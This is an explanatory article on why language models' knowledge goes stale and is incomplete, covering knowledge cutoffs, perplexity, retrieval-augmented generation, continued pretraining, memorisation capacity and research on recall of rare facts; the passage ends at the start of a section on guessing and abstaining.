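# Retrieval and Continued Training as Remedies for Outdated and Incomplete Knowledge in Language Models

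## Why a trained model's knowledge is dated and incomplete

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and people then use it for months or years. The training text includes little or nothing written after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model lacks information about later events. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the cutoff was September 2024. Language models also get many older facts wrong, because training preserves only part of what the text contained. Developers mainly address these problems by giving the model documents when it answers or by training it further on newer text.

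### How facts get into the weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. After "so long and thanks for", it might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

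The network's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter.

During pretraining, a language model receives part of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program compares that prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The model learns facts as a by-product. For example, it predicts the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" better if its weights favour Virginia Woolf, and every similar sentence in the training text pushes them further that way. The training program never stores these sentences with their dates and sources. Later stages of training teach the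 model to follow instructions and to reason, but most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no documents supplied.

### The context window

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When someone types a question, the software turns it into tokens, runs them through the network, and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. Each new token thus depends on the weights and all the text before it. The context window is the text the model can draw on in this way, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model learned from. The leading Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's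 *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

A model can answer from its weights or from text in its input. Text in the input can change the answer completely without changing the weights, but its effect ends with the conversation. The "memory" features of chat products do not change the weights either. The software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the input of the next.

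*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that tested small models with and without a document to draw on. The models were trained on news that ended in different years. When asked without a document who held various government posts in 2019, they did much worse the earlier their training text ended. In a separate reading test, each question came with the 2009 news article it was about. A model with training text up to the end of 2008 and one with text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap. The answers could be copied from the articles, which makes this an easy case for an outdated model, but retrieval aims to create the same situation.

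### Perplexity

Writing questions for every new month of news is laborious. Researchers often measure instead how well a model predicts a text, and the usual measure is perplexity: the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of *t* tokens, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* sets it out,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ] )

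where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token in view of the first, and so on. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. Their average, with the sign reversed, is 1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 gives a perplexity of 4. The model did as well as if it had faced a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the third token is instead part of a name that hardly appeared in the training text, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.001, the average rises to 2.996 and the perplexity rises fivefold to 20.

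A stale model predicts new names and words poorly. Lazaridou and colleagues tested a model trained on text up to September 2017 on news from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity over all words was about 22. They also measured it on 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. When such a word first appeared in an article, perplexity was about 695. At the second appearance, it was about 76 if the first was still within the model's context, and above 2,700 if it was not. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from whether the model had the word in its context to copy.

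Perplexity figures are comparable only when they are measured the same way, because they depend on how the text is split into tokens and how much earlier text the model has at each step. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2 Large, an old model, has a perplexity of 19.44 when the test text is cut into separate blocks. The figure falls to 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which gives most tokens more preceding text. A low perplexity also doesn't prove that a model has its facts right, since names, dates and figures make up a small share of most texts.

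### Staleness and lossy memory

A hypothetical example shows the difference between dated and incomplete knowledge. Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff is the end of June, and a train operator called Alder Rail appoints a new chief executive at the end of August. When a user asks in October who runs Alder Rail, the model names the old chief executive because its knowledge is dated. The same user then asks when a small museum was founded, and the model answers 1931, although the correct year, 1926, appeared on three web pages in its training text.

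The mistake about Alder Rail is staleness, an error that arises because the world changed after the cutoff. The answer was right in June. Years of news stories had linked the old name to the job, and the weights reproduce that link, so even a model that remembered its training text perfectly would make the same mistake.

The mistake about the museum comes from lossy memory, the failure of a model's weights to keep every fact in its training text. The founding year has not changed, so a later cutoff would not by itself have corrected the answer.

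Real errors are not always this easy to classify. If Alder Rail had made its appointment in mid-June, the training text might have included a handful of pages with the new name and thousands with the old one. The model would probably still give the old name. This would look like staleness to the user, but strictly it would be lossy memory, because the training text contained the right answer.

Three pages are very few for a model to learn a fact from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model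 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had few. The researchers counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, but when they read a sample, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents by their count may therefore include only three or four that state the fact, about as many as the museum has.

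A recent model that can't recall a museum's founding year may still have stored it in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point just before the fact and had it continue the text or answer a question there. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions (for example, from the museum to the year and from the year to the museum). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for rare facts. For the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of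 those it had stored. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if either of two prompts brought it out, but as recalled only if the model could answer all four questions. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so a museum described on three obscure pages may well have left a fainter trace. The distinction between storage and recall still matters, because the same wrong answer can have two causes. If the weights don't contain 1926, no prompt will retrieve it. If they do, the opening paragraphs of one of the three pages might be enough to bring it out, and so might thinking, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for it had stored but could not recall directly. Thinking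 cannot recover the name of Alder Rail's new chief executive, because the weights don't contain it.

Both kinds of failure are forms of lossy memory, but only the first concerns how much a model of a given size can store.

### Two remedies

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means finding relevant documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Typically, an organisation splits its documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever selects the best-matching passages and adds them to the context window with the question. In live web search, the model instead sends queries to a search engine and reads current pages while it answers. Neither method changes the model's weights, so answering the next user who asks about Alder Rail requires another search.

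In continued pretraining, developers update a trained model's weights by resuming next-token training on a large body of new text, such as web pages published since the cutoff. If enough of those pages name the new chief executive of Alder Rail, that name becomes the most likely continuation of a sentence about who holds the job, and the model can then give it without being shown a document. But weights adjusted to fit the new text may fit the old text less well. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier knowledge or skills catastrophic forgetting, and they try to limit it by mixing some of the older training text into the new, a method called replay.

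Some of this work is called online language modelling. "Online" here is a machine-learning term for training on data as they arrive, and has nothing to do with web search. In practice the phrase covers two different routines. In periodic retraining, developers collect a new crawl, a bulk copy of a large part of the web, every few months and train on it. A Hugging Face community project called Online Language Modelling did this for models dated October and December 2022. In the other routine, developers update a model from a stream of documents, changing the weights slightly as each document or batch arrives. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this with news articles in order of publication. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (2023) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which nobody marks the facts in the stream that are worth keeping. A periodically retrained model becomes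 outdated again between crawls. A stream could in principle bring a model the news about Alder Rail on the day of the announcement, but perhaps in a single article, and models retain facts least reliably when so little text mentions them.

Retrieval could in principle fix both problems. One page about the appointment is enough for Alder Rail, and any one of the three old pages is enough for the museum, because the model can read the year instead of recalling it. This works only if a relevant page exists, the search finds it, and the model follows it even when its weights favour another answer, as they do for Alder Rail.

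Continued training is better suited to fixing staleness than lossy memory. Text from after the cutoff will contain the change at Alder Rail, probably many times if the company is large, but little about the museum. A new crawl may well pick up the same three pages about the museum, which would give the model another chance to learn the founding year, but through the same process that failed to make it available the first time. Developers who wanted the year in the weights would have to target it specifically, for instance by repeating those pages many times or adding text that states the fact in many different ways.

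## How fast a model's knowledge goes out of date

A new model's knowledge is already months old at release, because developers need time after the data cutoff to finish training and testing. It becomes more outdated for as long as people use the model. How much accuracy the model loses depends on what people ask and on how well the training text covered the last months before the cutoff.

### Cutoff and release dates

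Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The lag was two months, counted from the end of June. The table lists the lag for other models, also counted from the last day of the stated cutoff month.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | 5 months |
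| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | January 2025 | 9½ months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | September 2024 | 10 months |

The cutoffs for the five newer models come from the developers' pages: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* and Google's *Gemini models*. The release dates for the two Gemini models come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries. For GPT-6 Astra, the date is when the model was announced, according to LLM Reference, an independent catalogue.

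In this small selection, the lag fell from about ten months in 2025 to two to five months in 2026. It is unclear whether the newest models continue this trend. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices and test results but no cutoff. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give these models' input limits and features but not their cutoffs. The cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is also unconfirmed.

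A model's knowledge is already out of date at release, and it gets older for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its most recent knowledge will be 14 months old. *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS's page for customers who rent that model, gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest end date, more than 16 months after the model's cutoff. Small, cheap models can have even older knowledge. When Fable 5.1 came out, the cheapest model in Anthropic's comparison table was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose February 2025 cutoff was already 18 months past.

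### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Haiku 4.5 has two cutoffs. Its reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which Anthropic says its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", is February 2025. Its training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The model has therefore seen some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic does not consider its knowledge of that period reliable. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

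Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the Gemini 3 family. In those domains, the lag at release would have been 19 months instead of five. A likely explanation is that Google built the model on the same pretraining as its predecessors and added newer text for only some subjects, though the model card doesn't confirm this.

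Even when a developer collects all available text up to the cutoff, that text covers the last months thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose a bridge collapses in May, and a model's cutoff is the end of June. Its training text will contain the first news reports, many of them written before anyone knew the cause. The official inquiry, the court cases, the engineering papers and most of the encyclopedia article will come later. A model with a cutoff two years later can learn from all of these. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question far more accurately when many training documents are relevant to it, so the first model may be unable to answer a question about where the bridge collapsed, even though the collapse came before its cutoff.

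New crawls also collect old text. A crawl in June 2026 gathers whatever is online at the time, including news stories from 2015, abandoned blogs and copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years ago and never updated. The crawl date is therefore the latest possible date of the contents, and most of the pages may be much older.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure a model's "effective cutoff" for a particular source, which is the date at which the model's knowledge of the source best matches the source. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news.

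Their method relies on documents that exist in many dated versions. For Wikipedia, the researchers took 5,000 heavily edited articles and collected the text of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on each version and averaged the results for each month. A model that learned mainly from the articles as they stood in early 2020 should predict those versions best, because versions from 2017 lack some of the sentences it learned and versions from 2022 contain sentences it has never seen. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff. Because the same articles are used for every month, a change in subject matter can't explain the differences between months.

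The Pile, an open dataset, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. For models trained on it, the method gave a date close to March 2020, which is good evidence that the method works. For several other models, including ones trained on the open dataset RedPajama, the effective cutoff was years earlier than the date of the Wikipedia copy that the developers had deliberately included.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in open datasets why a model's knowledge can be older than its newest training data. New crawls contained many old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the software developers use to remove duplicates missed many of them. This software easily catches identical pages, but two copies of an article may differ in a few edited sentences or in the menus around the text. An article might then appear once in its current form and twenty times in older forms, so the model would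 learn mostly from the older ones.

The test measures average perplexity, which indicates only which version of an article the model's predictions resemble most, so a model whose effective cutoff is 2019 may still know a famous event of 2022. The test also requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester chooses. Companies generally don't provide these for their commercial models, so outsiders can't easily use the test to check the dates in the table above.

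### Early measurements of decline

Lazaridou and colleagues' *Mind the Gap*, the 2021 study of small models trained on date-stamped news, also measured how much worse a model predicts text when it is out of date. To separate this effect from the difficulty of the 2018 and 2019 news itself, the researchers trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One had text only up to September 2017, while the control also had text from 2018 and 2019, excluding the articles used in the test.

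| Test text from 2018–2019 | Control's perplexity | Outdated model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public news collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

A 6% increase means that the outdated model gave the actual next token a probability about 6% lower on average (using the geometric mean). Although this looks small, the drop was mostly on names and numbers, the details people read the news for. The model's predictions also worsened faster on articles about politics and sport than on those about other subjects.

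The gap widened as the test articles got further past the end of the training text. A larger model predicted text better overall but went out of date in the same way. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) later found in *TiC-LM* that models trained on old web crawls are also worse at predicting text from newer ones.

Perplexity does not measure how much worse a model becomes at practical tasks. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) tested this on eight tasks that used tweets, scientific papers, news articles and restaurant reviews, with examples of each spanning at least five years. For each task, they divided the examples by date, trained a separate model on each period, and tested every model on all the periods. They then calculated how much performance fell for each year between training and test.

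The rate of decline differed widely between tasks. The models lost several points a year at telling from a tweet whether a US politician was a Democrat or a Republican, on a 0-to-100 scale that accounts for both false alarms and misses. They lost almost nothing at predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. Politicians tweet about whatever is in the news, whereas people praise and criticize restaurants in much the same words from year to year.

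Luu and colleagues also pretrained some models further on text from the test period before training them on the task. This helped a little, but much less than training on task examples from that period. The models had become outdated partly in how they connected words to answers, and plain text from the right year did little to correct this. The study is therefore weaker evidence about factual knowledge, because a classifier can mislabel new tweets even when its information about who is in office is correct.

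### Daily Oracle

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduces Daily Oracle, a test that comes closer to the questions people ask about current events. A program generates its questions from each day's news. The original version covers January 2020 to December 2024 and contains roughly 31,000 questions, about half true-or-false and half multiple-choice with four options.

The program selects several articles from a given day, some at random and some on the subjects that received the most coverage. A language model summarises what is new in each article and writes questions about it, phrased as predictions, such as whether a bill will pass by the end of the month or which of four teams will win a final. For multiple-choice questions, the model also writes three plausible wrong answers. It then scores each question against a list of requirements, for example that the article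 supports the answer and that nobody could have looked up the answer before the article appeared. The program discards questions that score badly. Since no person has to write anything, the collection can grow every day.

Dai and colleagues put the questions, without any supporting documents, to models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. A model may remember an event from before its cutoff, but it has to forecast later events from what it knows of the background. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from about 65% for those dated at the start of 2020 to about 51% for those dated at the end of 2024, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, it fell from about 58% to about 52%.

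Accuracy declined gradually in the months before the cutoff and faster afterwards. This fits the fact that training text contains little about events just before the cutoff, and it is another reason to treat a stated cutoff as the end of a period in which the model's knowledge gradually declines.

The researchers then let the models use articles retrieved by a keyword search for each question. All the articles were published before a set date and before the day of the answer, so they could update a model on the background without revealing what happened. The articles raised accuracy for some models, and newer articles helped more than older ones, but accuracy still trended downward. For Llama 3 8B, articles from before its own cutoff could make the answers worse.

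In a further test, each model received the article from which its question had been written. Accuracy was far higher than in the other tests but still declined somewhat for later questions. Dai and colleagues take this decline as a sign that outdated knowledge makes new text harder for a model to interpret, and they argue that models need regular retraining even when they have retrieval. The evidence is only suggestive, because the questions from 2024 may have been harder than those from 2020. The news differs from year to year, and the program did not hold difficulty constant.

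The models in the study are now old, and a model with a June 2026 cutoff could have been trained on text about every event in the original collection. Its accuracy on those questions would be weak evidence of how it handles this autumn's events. The program can generate new questions about recent events, which is the main advantage of the design over a fixed list.

### Facts that change at different speeds

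Daily Oracle consists entirely of news, and a test built from chemistry textbooks would show almost no decline over five years. Some facts change quickly, such as a share price, the leader of a sports league or the latest version of a program. Others change every few years, such as heads of government and city populations, and some never change, such as the year of a treaty or the author of a novel.

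A calculation shows how this affects an average. Suppose a model answers every question in a set correctly at its cutoff. One third of the answers each have a 10% chance of changing in any month, another third have a 1% chance, and the rest never change. For a group with a monthly chance *h*, the expected share of answers still correct after *t* months is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, provided that no answer changes back.

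| Months since cutoff | Fast-changing (10% a month) | Slow-changing (1% a month) | Never-changing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 28% | 89% | 100% | 72% |
| 24 | 8% | 79% | 100% | 62% |

Over the first year, accuracy on the whole set falls by about 2.3 percentage points a month, though none of the three groups declines at that rate. Over the second year, the world changes just as fast, but the overall decline slows to less than one point a month because most of the fast-changing answers are already wrong.

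The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions concern facts that never change, 15% slow-changing facts and 5% fast-changing ones, the same model still gets 95% right after a year. If 10% concern facts that never change, 20% slow-changing facts and 70% fast-changing ones, it gets 47% right. A history teacher and a sports reporter could therefore disagree about whether this model was out of date, even if both described their experience of it accurately.

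In practice, facts also change less regularly than a monthly rate suggests. An election can replace a whole government in a week, and most of the new ministers may then stay in office for years. A model with a cutoff just before the election is wrong about nearly all of them from the start, while one with a cutoff a few months later may stay right for a long time.

The calculation doesn't cover new events. The winner of the 2026 World Cup will never change, but a model with a cutoff before the final has no old answer to give. Its response may be a guess, a statement that it lacks the information, or a false claim that the match hasn't been played.

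A developer can keep most answers about slow-changing facts correct by releasing a model with a newer cutoff every few months. But share prices and live scores change many times between the cutoff and even the fastest release. A model can report these correctly only if it receives the current values when it answers.

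## How much of its training text a model can hold

Even a model trained on text up to yesterday could get the museum's founding year wrong. Its weights take up far less space than its training text, so they cannot hold all of that text word for word. Much of any text can be predicted from the rest, so the weights don't need to store every word. Data compression theory offers a way to measure, in bits, how much the weights must store.

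### Prediction and compression

Any program that predicts text can also compress it. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can record that token in −log₂ *p* bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The three tokens in the earlier perplexity example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so they take 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. A token with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits.

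Arithmetic coding produces a code for a whole text that is less than two bits longer than this total. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It divides that interval among the possible second letters in the same way and keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36 for I, which has a probability of 0.6. After the last letter, the encoder writes just enough binary digits to identify the remaining interval, in this case 0101010. Unlikely letters leave a narrower interval, which takes more digits to identify. The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the text exactly.

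Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average −log *p*, which also minimises the compressed size of the training text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) describes the same equivalence.

Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The compressed file was 8.3% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program. But decompressing it also requires the model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed version with the weights included was 140 times as large as the original.

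The method is lossless because the compressed file corrects the model's wrong predictions. Suppose a model reads the museum's web page up to the words "founded in" and gives 1931 a probability of 0.3 and 1926, the correct year, a probability of 0.125. The file then uses 3 bits to encode 1926. Recall from the weights alone is lossy because a chatbot has no such file to correct it. When a user asks for the founding year, its most likely answer is 1931.

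A high compression rate doesn't prove that a model has stored the text. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed photographs better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. It did this by picking up patterns in the part of each sample it had already processed.

### The "blurry JPEG" comparison

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Chiang (2023) compared chatbots to JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company, where workers in 2013 copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy gave all three as 14.13. The copier's compression software had treated the labels as alike and stored only one, which was then printed three times with no visible blurring. Chiang argued that chatbots' false statements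 are errors of the same kind, plausible enough that a reader can detect them only by checking the original.

This description fits recall from the weights alone. The answer 1931 fills a gap with a plausible year, and nothing about it shows that the right one is missing. But the loss comes from using the weights without a compressed file of the text, which would let the same weights restore it exactly.

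In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce passages of their training text verbatim, which contradicts Chiang's claim that anyone who looks for an exact sequence of words will find only an approximation. Larger models do this more often, and it is more common when the training text contained more copies of the passage or the prompt includes a longer extract. Unlike a JPEG, which loses some detail across the whole picture, a language model may keep a much-copied passage word for word and lose an obscure page completely.

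In his essay, Chiang imagines compressing a copy of the web to a hundredth of its size, and concludes that a program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it will invent a good deal. How much it invents depends on what it discarded. As Chiang also points out, a program that has the laws of physics can drop many words from pages about physics and still reconstruct them.

### Two measurements of capacity

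Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts to measure how many facts a model can hold. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and turned these details into short biographies with varied wording. Because the details are random, a model can't infer one from another, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information they contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and all of a person's details except the name carry about 48 bits in total.

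The researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on these biographies. They calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details, ignoring the surrounding words. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. The models' depth and width made little difference. When the text stated each fact only 100 times, capacity peaked at about 1 bit per parameter.

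In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits, or 704 bits per sequence. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to record the sequences with the model's help than without it. This difference was the amount the model had memorised.

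As the dataset grew, the amount of information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space went unused.

The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit in strings that the model saw repeatedly in identical form, often thousands of times. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and details. Their models also had to learn the English sentences around the details, which takes up capacity but adds nothing to the count. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could give the details in answer to questions, which is a stricter requirement than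 continuing a familiar string. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for estimating how many facts a model can hold.

Both are ceilings that researchers reached under favourable conditions, with models far smaller than commercial ones. Web text is much less favourable. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact was stated 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token before every useful passage, much like adding "wikipedia.org" to the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, raised that fraction to half.

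### Comparing the weights with the text

Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A token of English text is about four characters long on average, and each character takes one byte, so the raw training text comes to roughly 60 terabytes. That is nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. (Morris and colleagues give about 7 terabytes for the same number of tokens, but this would be less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.)

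The model would not need to store most of those 60 terabytes, because spelling, grammar and stock phrases are largely predictable. If all the text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, about 5 terabytes would remain. This is probably too low for the web as a whole, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. But web text is also very repetitive, and the model would need to store the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall only once, even if ten thousand pages gave it.

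Much of a model's training text is wording rather than knowledge. One sentence in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies mentions "mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at a university, and only the university's name counts as knowledge. They roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and the non-overlapping contents of English textbooks total about 20 billion words but contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, the Llama model could hold 16 billion bits. So the 17,000 to 1 ratio of text to weights does not mean that the model keeps only one fact in 17,000.

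A lack of space alone doesn't explain the museum error. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information, assuming some 500 plausible years. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for hundreds of millions of such dates, even with the names attached. But three web pages fall far short of the 100 or 1,000 statements of each fact in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

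### Which facts are lost

Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant training documents. To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, they looked at how well people answered the same questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for models.

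More training data or larger models would improve a model's knowledge of rare facts only slowly. Kandpal and colleagues found that datasets collected in different ways cover much the same facts, and they expected little improvement from a dataset five times as large. Larger models did better on questions about rare facts, improving by a steady amount for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model would need about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to answer such questions well.

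In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to test knowledge of obscure subjects. They made about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a certain film, from 16 types of fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without documents to consult, the best version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly.

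On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, while open models with 20 billion and 6 billion parameters scored 16% and 15%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. These scores probably overstate what the models had stored about obscure subjects, because some answers are easy to guess. A model can often guess a person's country from their name, and it can do fairly well on questions about the colour of something by answering "red".

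These models are small and old by current standards, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Li asked 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At a given size, models released in 2026 did not do measurably better than those from 2023. Developers have found ways to get better reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but they apparently haven't found ways to store more facts in them.

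The design of Li's test may somewhat exaggerate the effect of model size. Li sorted the questions into tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Still, the results suggest that even the best models lack many obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall, but the best models scored only 22–28% in the most obscure tier, and some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

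Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, separated the effects of size and frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. A program then checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference against catalogues. For 16 models of known size and similar design, the researchers fitted the formula

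quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the data. These two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the steep middle part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the families.

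Smith and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The formula is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The models could also give any references on a topic, so their answers could be skewed toward the best-known works.

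*Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports the effect of reducing storage in models that look up information in a separate table. When the researchers stored that table much more coarsely, a DeepSeek model lost 6.2 percentage points on the least popular quarter of PopQA and only 1.5 on the most popular quarter. The rarest facts are not always the most affected, since a Qwen model lost the most on the second-least popular quarter.

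The strongest evidence that large models retain rare facts is Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test, in which the best models had stored nearly all the facts tested. Larger models stored more. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion had failed to store only 23%. Recall also depended on the form of the question. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, so the link was stored in both directions.

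Li's hardest questions go well beyond Wikipedia's better-known pages, including some about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts that the model had stored and by 11 for popular ones. In Li's test, however, thinking helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the most obscure one. A plausible explanation is that the models have stored many moderately obscure facts that they can't easily recall, but haven't stored the most obscure ones.

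### Guessing and abstaining

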